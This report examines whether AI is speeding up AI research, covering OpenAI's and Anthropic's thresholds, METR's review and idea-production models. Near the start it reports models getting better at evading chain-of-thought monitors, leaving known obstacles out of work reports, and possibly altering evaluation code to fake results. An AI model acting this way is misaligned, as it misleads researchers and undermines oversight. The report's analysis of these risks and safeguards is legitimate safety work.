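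None of these tests directly measures what the 2025 definition describes. A faster training script doesn't show how much a model helps a researcher over a month of ordinary work, so OpenAI has to judge that itself. In thezvi's view, the tests are inadequate alone but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

The gap between the two models also varies by measure. Astra reportedly saved about three times as much training time as Sol on the small-model test, but the two score almost the same on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, many of its employees use Sol as their default model for technical and other work. The rating describes what Astra can do, but it is little evidence of how much either model has sped up OpenAI's research.

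OpenAI calls Astra its first externally deployed model to meet the High threshold. An unreleased model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, could still have met it earlier. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The rating didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra or using it for research, but it came with precautions against two dangers in particular. The first is that a model corrupts research that people later rely on. In the optimiser example, an agent could alter the evaluation code so that the saving appears to hold on larger models. The researcher would then report a success, and the company might build the faulty method into its next large model. The second is that an agent obtains passwords or model weights and uses them without permission.

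To guard against both, OpenAI has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened its containment of models during training and testing. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

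Some of the card's other findings make the precautions look less secure. In some tests, but not all, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Both new models were also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Researchers who rely on those reports need to know about the obstacles. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them, but thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose most of its value soon.

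### Anthropic's test for a doubling of progress

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the two ways of meeting the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, neither of which depends on a set of test scores. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate.

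This is a test of acceleration, and Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity "is not the same idea". Anthropic compares its current pace with two baselines, which can give quite different results. One is the fastest progress it sustained before AI contributed much, and the other is the pace it would expect now without significant help from AI. Suppose a company's models gained at most 12 points a year on a capability index before AI helped. The company has since hired more researchers, so it would now expect 15 points a year without AI. Its models actually gain 24, which is twice the old record but only 1.6 times the pace expected without AI. Doubling that expected pace would take 30 points a year.

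The doubling counts only if automated research, rather than more staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, so a single jump that soon levels off wouldn't count. But Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI caused the doubling, or attribute all of it to AI.

The threshold also applies before the doubling has happened, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" it. Including expectations makes sense because evidence of faster research arrives late. If research sped up in January, the models it produced might appear in June, and it might take two or three more models to distinguish a new trend from a lucky release. By then, the company could have worked at the higher speed for a year without the matching precautions.

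### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. In its February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and judged the evidence inadequate.

Besides its broader objections to the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer is more than 5% of the sample.

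METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. But it accepted the conclusion because its own later tests showed that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and there were no public reports that the model had automated any of those fields. METR urged Anthropic to publish evidence that would reveal acceleration earlier. It reached the same verdict in an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

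According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, and its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come mainly from causes other than AI, but it believed AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued.

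METR read the unredacted version of this report and concluded in November that the public version understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the unredacted version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unredacted version. At that pace, progress that normally takes two years would take one year and less than a week, so "about 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

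Anthropic's public statement was still a fair summary of its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The statement omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not.

Another critic of the August report, thezvi, complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes several objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

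### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Within three months of the August report, Anthropic's stated position had changed completely:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Research is faster with AI, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Before 5 November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Acceleration of 1.7 |
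| 2 November | Amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

The two latest statements are compatible. The system card concerns one released model. In the prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells shares, Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner's article quotes both documents and credits a bot as co-author, but the filings are public, so readers can check the quotations.

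METR's estimate of acceleration, published on 5 November, was somewhat higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card, partly because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae reports. A card based on released models can miss progress in models that the company's researchers already use daily.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, a few days before Anthropic reached the same conclusion. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and saw only the public version. Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its fastest sustained progress, and the same models would show less acceleration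 against a faster period. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities in general.

In the original prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Anthropic says much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which makes the decision to rely on expectations easier to understand. A company's statement that it hasn't met such a threshold may therefore be out of date when it appears.

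Anthropic may have had legal and financial reasons to make the declaration when it did. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose important risks, and omitting this one could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits. Some investors may also see rapid progress as a reason to buy shares. These motives don't make the declaration false, but it still needs evidence.

Most of that evidence isn't public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, which matter most to a decision based on expectations. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when it expects it. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up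 are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### What follows from crossing the line

Anthropic's policy describes what the company plans to have in place by the time the threshold is met, but doesn't commit it to stop or slow down at that point. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez picks out two aims: making Anthropic's AI harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

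Anthropic calls the monitoring part "eyes on everything". This part would record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The need for such monitoring grows as more of the work is automated. When an agent changes a training script today, a person can usually read the change. If agents make thousands of changes a day and other agents review them, people may no longer understand how a model was built. Anthropic warns investors of a similar loss of visibility.

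The company also plans more ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models are aligned. Some of these checks use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and others involve trying to provoke bad behaviour. It wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. The company doesn't have to meet these goals before continuing its research. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

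The date Anthropic crossed the threshold matters because it planned these precautions for that moment. If it crossed by 15 July, nearly four months passed before it said so. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, its standing against the policy and new safety measures. On 10 November, the company was still "evaluating the implications". To check the declaration, outsiders would need Anthropic to show them the forecast behind it and the baseline it used. To check the response, they would also need it to say which of the planned precautions already work.

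## Estimating whether AI progress itself has sped up

To estimate the acceleration that Anthropic declared, an analyst plots the capability scores of a company's successive models against time and picks a date when the trend may have changed. She fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

Suppose a company's best models have these invented scores on a capability index:

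| Time | Score |
|---|---|
| 18 months before the break | 117.5 |
| 12 months before | 125 |
| 6 months before | 132.5 |
| At the break | 140 |
| 4 months after | 149.5 |
| 8 months after | 159 |
| 12 months after | 168.5 |

The scores rise by 15 points a year before the break and by 28.5 points a year after it. The acceleration is 28.5 / 15 = 1.9, so in the year after the break the company made progress that would have taken 1.9 years at the old pace.

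Real scores scatter around the lines, and a single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose the company keeps gaining 15 points a year, apart from a one-time jump that puts the model at eight months and its successor 8 points above the trend. The scores from the break onwards are 140, 145, 158 and 163. The best line through them rises by 24.6 points a year, an apparent acceleration of 1.64. With another year of models at the old pace, the estimate would fall to 1.29. Testing more models is the best way to tell a jump from a lasting change in pace, but they take time to build.

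The slopes also don't show why progress sped up. More staff, more chips, a better training method or help from AI would each make the later line steeper, so the analyst needs other data to tell these causes apart.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published estimates of this kind in April 2026 alongside Claude Mythos Preview, using AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With a break in the trend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the same scores gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The slope after the later break covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview, so one unusually good model can make it very steep.

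Anthropic attributed the gain to the work of its staff and gave no details. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. Of the several explanations he weighed, he considered two the most plausible. The first is that the result may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have caught up after lagging behind other companies. The second is that Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large.

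If size was the reason, a model of the usual size from the same months should have stayed on the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, stayed close to it. Anthropic placed it 1.0 point above the line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This fits the size explanation, but it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because a model announced nine days later could hardly have benefited much.

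Todd doubted that AI had caused the jump. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4, but he put more trust in an estimate of 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose formula Kwa used. Because research also needs compute, an uplift of 1.6 would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2, whereas making six months of progress in two would require a factor of 3.

METR's time-horizon tests later provided a partly independent check. From the AECI score, Todd had expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% time horizon of around six hours, up from one hour for Opus 4.6. METR measured about four hours, which was still a fourfold increase between models released two months apart, so the jump wasn't just an artefact of Anthropic's index. But both measures probably lean towards coding and other agent work, so they could both miss the same things.

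The data available in the spring couldn't show whether progress had jumped once or permanently sped up. Answering that required data from later models, including some that Anthropic hadn't released.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff studied those models, among other things, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They had not expected a marked acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the assessment. Some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

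thezvi quotes the list of what Anthropic shared. It includes benchmark scores for internal models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents, and staff surveys by team. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with the two Anthropic researchers who, in its view, knew most about measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld some data that it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes, so the scores are Anthropic's own. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

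The most important additions were three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Unreleased models have no release date, so METR needed another way to place them on the chart. Brinsa points to the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

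Mixing release dates with dates of first internal use would distort the slope. Suppose a company releases one model a year, each two months after its staff first use it, and each scores 15 points higher than the last. If the analyst dates the old model by its release and the new one by its first internal use, the gap between them shrinks from twelve months to ten, and the pace appears to be 18 points a year instead of 15.

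METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the same assessment, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

The new models raised the estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, and made a lasting change in pace more plausible. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a single step up at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, though he concedes that one could argue for this from the public models alone.

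### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. According to Brinsa, different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Such an assumption can matter because it may stretch one part of the scale more than another. Suppose a different assumption shrinks the distances between tasks by a third, but only above the level models had reached at the break. The later gain then falls from 28.5 points to 19 and the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.27, although every model has solved the same tasks as before.

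All the variants in this range show some acceleration, but an acceleration of 1.1 would be too small to distinguish from chance. The data therefore support a speed-up much more strongly than they support the value of 1.9.

The baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year but it averaged only 15 in that period, the later pace of 28.5 is 1.9 times the measured pace but only 1.6 times the normal one.

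The index also mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on these than on open-ended work. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The rate of improvement on AECI could double while models' ability to choose a good research question kept improving at its old pace.

The estimate may also be too low. The German reprint by uncutnews.ch lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and evidence that AECI had at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. A straight line fitted to a full year of scores would average out any recent rise in the growth rate.

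METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. Most of those on the project concluded, from the index and from evidence they had seen inside Anthropic, that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### Why compute isn't the main explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Larger training runs were the obvious rival explanation, and Todd had taken it seriously for Mythos Preview. Compute could still have contributed to progress in both periods. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra chips improve its models each year but don't explain why the models started improving faster.

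This also means that size, which looked like a reasonable explanation for one model in April, is a much less convincing one for the whole year to October. METR had compute figures, which outsiders lack, for many kinds of training. But its conclusion doesn't rule out other inputs. For example, a company could have given its researchers many more chips for experiments without its final training runs growing any faster.

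Hiring could also explain some of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. Another said that their team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Both may be right about their own teams. New staff also use AI, so some progress comes from hiring and AI together, and dividing the credit for it requires an arbitrary choice.

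### What an 80% share means

METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Infobae reports. This is a share of the increase in pace, which is easy to confuse with a share of all progress. The pace without AI would then be

pace without AI = old pace + (1 − share) × (new pace − old pace).

With the invented numbers, progress without AI would be 15 + 0.2 × 13.5 = 17.7 points a year. AI would be adding the other 10.8 points, or 38% of current progress. Other changes alone would have Anthropic moving 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI would be multiplying that pace by 28.5 / 17.7 = 1.6.

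The multiplier depends heavily on the total acceleration. The table applies the same 80% share to METR's central estimate and to the two other values that wouldn't have surprised it:

| Total acceleration | Pace without AI, relative to the old pace | AI's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

The calculation assumes that progress without AI would be at least as fast as before. That may be wrong, because improvements tend to get harder to find. If progress without AI would have slowed to 12 points a year, AI would now be adding 16.5 points, more than the whole increase of 13.5. An 80% share therefore implies that hiring and other changes have more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

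METR calls its figure of 80% for AI's share of the speed-up a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Even Anthropic's staff, who can see all the data, did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI, so readers can check the arithmetic but not the 80% it relies on.

METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, and that AI mattered more by October 2026. If the pace stayed about the same throughout, AI's contribution must have grown just as the other causes faded, which would be something of a coincidence. It may be more plausible that the pace rose in stages, first for other reasons and then because of AI. The single figure of 1.9 for the whole year would not show these stages.

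### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, its uplift to researchers must be even larger. Cotra works out how much larger in three steps.

The first separates better methods from larger training runs. Suppose each contributed half of the earlier 15 points a year. If larger training runs still add 7.5 points, better methods must now add 21 to reach 28.5, which is 2.8 times their old contribution. For a full doubling of the overall rate, Cotra estimates that this factor would be 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

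The second step estimates how much researchers' output must rise to explain the faster progress in methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, researchers' output must rise by the square of the speedup in methods, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times implies an uplift of 4 to 9 times. With the 80% share and the invented numbers, methods would add 10.2 points a year without AI and 21 with it. That is a speedup of 2.06 times, which implies an uplift of 4.2 times, near the bottom of that range.

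In the third step, Cotra accounts for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need an ever larger uplift to keep the new pace. She estimates that the uplift needed after several months of faster progress is about 10, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

She notes that this is surprisingly close to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support for either number, because other models of research require quite different uplifts. Under the formula Kwa used, a doubling requires an uplift of only 3.5, while Anthropic estimated in April that it requires about 40. If Anthropic's estimate was right, an uplift of 12 would be far too small to explain what METR found.

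### Anthropic's reply

McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but didn't give his own number. In the post that ETV Bharat quotes, he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Staff had told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that there were some signs fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

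McCandlish has seen the redacted evidence, so his agreement is some evidence. But he works for the company that chose what to redact, and it planned to sell shares days later. He defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, saying that faster competitors would increase the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

The argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is harder to apply to a statement of how much each type of evidence supports the 80% figure, because that needn't reveal how to build anything. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

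METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### One company and the whole frontier

Public data show no such change since October 2025. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers released models from all companies, has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

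AI progress has sped up once before. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence against a single straight-line trend in three of them, including its own index and METR's time horizons. Two lines fit best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact rate.

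That acceleration began while AI was giving researchers little help. In early 2025, the developers in METR's first trial were still slower with AI than without it. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research, and a similar change at Anthropic could explain part of the increase that began in late 2025.

A company can also speed up by catching up with its competitors. Suppose the best models in the industry improve by 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up in one year. Its models improve by 25 points that year. If they previously improved by 15 points a year, the company's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.67, even though the frontier is moving no faster than before.

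This explains much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview. Todd reported that the model was well above Anthropic's own trend but, by outside estimates, on the industry-wide trend in Epoch AI's index, where Anthropic had been behind. A reader of his post pointed out that the outside estimates were conversions of Anthropic's own scores, so the two results are not independent evidence.

Anthropic had also apparently set the conversion's scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. Such a mistake affects comparisons with other companies' models, but not the estimated acceleration.

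The same question about one company versus the industry applies to revenue, which Todd likes as a measure because it is hard to game. By his figures, the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. For example, if one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, which starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

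Catching up becomes a weaker explanation the further Anthropic's newest models get ahead, because a company can't keep catching up once it has reached the front. Outsiders can't yet tell how far ahead those models are. Epoch AI's index includes only models that outsiders can test, while METR's estimate includes three that they can't. If Anthropic has begun holding back stronger models for longer, its internal pace could rise while its public releases stay on trend.

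The two indices may also measure somewhat different abilities. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. If so, both trends could be accurate. Coding and agent work matter more for a feedback loop in AI research, so he would focus most on Anthropic's index. But Anthropic may work hardest on the tasks it chose for its own tests, which would make its progress look faster on those tasks than on others.

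Future releases will help separate these explanations. If a company starts level with the frontier and gains 28.5 points a year while the frontier gains 15, it will be 13.5 points ahead after a year, or about eleven months of progress at the frontier's rate. Points on the two indices aren't interchangeable, but a lead of that size should be visible on any broad set of tests. If Anthropic's next public models score close to Epoch AI's existing trend, catching up or the choice of tasks explains most of what METR measured. If they score far above it and rival companies' models don't, Anthropic has been moving faster than the rest of the industry.

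## Calculating whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades

Even if AI caused most of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, the company's progress could keep accelerating, settle at its new pace or slow down again. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find than the last, and the outcome depends on the balance between these two effects. Economists had an equation for the second effect long before anyone applied it to AI.

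### The idea production function

The equation describes software efficiency, S, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. If S doubles, the company can train an equally good model with half the computation. S grows at the rate

growth rate of S = θ · R^λ · S^(−β).

R is research input, the work that goes into finding better methods. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research input stays the same, the growth rate halves every time S doubles. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed.

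Economists call this an idea production function. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces this version to Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain productivity growth. It fits many fields in which steady progress takes more and more people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

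Suppose that AI does all the research, and that research input rises in proportion to S because more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to S^λ · S^(−β), or S^(λ−β). It rises with S if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

### Two worked cases

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of S takes 12 months. If r = 1.2, each doubling needs 2^(1/1.2) = 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers now get twice as much done, so the next doubling takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long, or about 10.7 months. If r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so the second takes about 16 months.

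| Doubling of S | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 12 | 39.4 |
| All five | 48 | 60 | 119 |

Software ends up 32 times as efficient in every column. With r = 0.7, the loop fades but progress doesn't stop.

With r = 1.2, the intervals shrink so steadily that the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 110 months. Software can't improve without limit, so r must eventually fall below 1, and the equation is only useful well before then.

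Duplicated effort makes both cases less extreme. If λ is 0.5 and r stays the same, five doublings take 54 months instead of 48 in the first case and 83 instead of 119 in the second.

### Fixed chips, remaining people and training runs

The calculations so far treat AI labour as the only research input. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds experiment compute as a second input and holds it fixed. The formula Kwa used gives researchers a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so doubling AI labour with fixed compute multiplies research input by only 1.46. In the first case above, where the loop sped up, each doubling now takes 1.78 / 1.46 = 1.22 times as long as the one before, so the loop fades and five doublings take 92 months.

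AI researchers may become smarter as well as more numerous. If each doubling of S gave the company twice as many AI researchers and made each able to do the work of two old ones, AI labour would quadruple. Research input would rise 2.14-fold, and the next doubling would take 0.83 times as long, even though the supply of chips stayed fixed.

These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If the two are complements, each addition of AI labour contributes less as the total grows, so a loop could speed up at first and then fade. Whitfill and Wu's two opposite estimates leave both outcomes open.

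Some methods also need a lot of training compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the company's training compute. At that limit, even a perfect automated researcher could make no further progress until the company got more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have found methods suited to large training runs because their compute kept growing. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods suited to small runs.

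Partial automation weakens the loop in a similar way to fixed chips. Suppose AI accounts for half of research input, with a weight of 0.5 in the formula, and people who don't get faster account for the other half. When AI labour doubles, research input rises 1.41-fold, and with r = 1.2 the next doubling takes 1.26 times as long. For the loop to speed up, AI's weight would have to exceed 1 / 1.2, or 83%. The share of tasks that AI leads is a different quantity, so a figure such as Anthropic's 26% can't be used directly as the weight.

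Training adds a delay, because a better method helps with research only after a company has trained a model with it. If a three-month training run follows every doubling in the first case, five doublings take 63 months instead of 48, and the interval between doublings can never fall below three months. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider this delay and the cost of experiments the two main obstacles to runaway progress.

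Eth and Davidson don't think either obstacle has to stop the feedback loop. They point out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could get shorter as research speeds up. But a company that uses a doubling of efficiency to halve its training time gets the same model sooner instead of a better one. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model that includes this tradeoff, and another in which automation arrives gradually. Neither changed their broad conclusions.

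### Estimates of r

If research input has grown steadily for years, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Chip density has doubled about every two years, or more than 20 times since the early 1970s, while the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace has doubled about four times, so r for chips is around 5. This means r can be far above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find.

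For AI software, the estimate of r depends heavily on what counts as research input. Suppose a chess program becomes 64 times as efficient in ten years, which is six doublings. If we count only the people working on that program, and their number grew 32-fold, or five doublings, r is 1.2. If we count everyone who studies game-playing programs, and their number grew only eightfold, or three doublings, r is 2. Erdil and colleagues discuss this choice for real chess programs and find no good rule for making it.

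Improvements can also come from outside the group. The efficiency of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, jumped in 2020 when it began to use neural networks. If we measured research input by counting chess programmers, we would credit them with a gain that owed much to AI research elsewhere. Erdil and colleagues add that often no measure of input explains the data significantly better than assuming that research effort makes no difference.

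*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider the underlying data very imperfect.

Davidson and Houlden start from similar evidence, then adjust it for limited compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, five doublings would take 28 months if r is 3.6 and 98 years if r is 0.4.

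Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r, so this figure follows almost entirely from the ends of the range they chose. If the range started at 0.25 instead of 0.4, the probability would be 48%. Their estimate and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on earlier work by Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho at Epoch AI, so the agreement between them adds little evidence.

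### What full automation would start

Davidson and Houlden use their range to simulate a company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and that the company gets no more chips. AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year in about 60% of their simulations, and more than ten years of progress in that time in about 20%.

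A year of progress here counts progress from both software and compute. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvements. At the median starting speed, with r exactly 1, the first year would bring eight years' worth of software improvements. The loop can therefore reach three years of progress without accelerating, and the result depends more on the assumed jump at the start than on r. Reaching ten years usually requires acceleration.

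Their simulation also limits software efficiency to somewhere between 6 and 16 powers of ten above the starting point. As software approaches the limit, r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero. With a starting value of 1.2 and a limit ten powers of ten away, r drops to 1 after five or six doublings. Progress would still be much faster than today, but from then on each doubling would take longer than the last.

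Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They assume that the company never pauses to check what its AI researchers are doing.

### Whether the loop is strong enough today

A company can find out whether its loop is close to speeding up before research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues built a series of models for this purpose. The simplest has one main loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The next adds human researchers and compute, and the loop weakens if these don't grow with it.

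Another model separates narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones contribute to the feedback loop. So algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in most jobs kept growing at its old pace, for instance because those jobs require data that research on algorithms can't supply.

For each model, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration". They prefer this term to recursive self-improvement, which some people use for any feedback at all and others only for full autonomy, as two of them explain in a note for METR. In the version they apply to data, the condition is

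r × (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) > 1.

The worked cases above implicitly set the product of the two effects to 1, since research input doubled whenever efficiency did. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure it instead:

1. They set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year.
2. From the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
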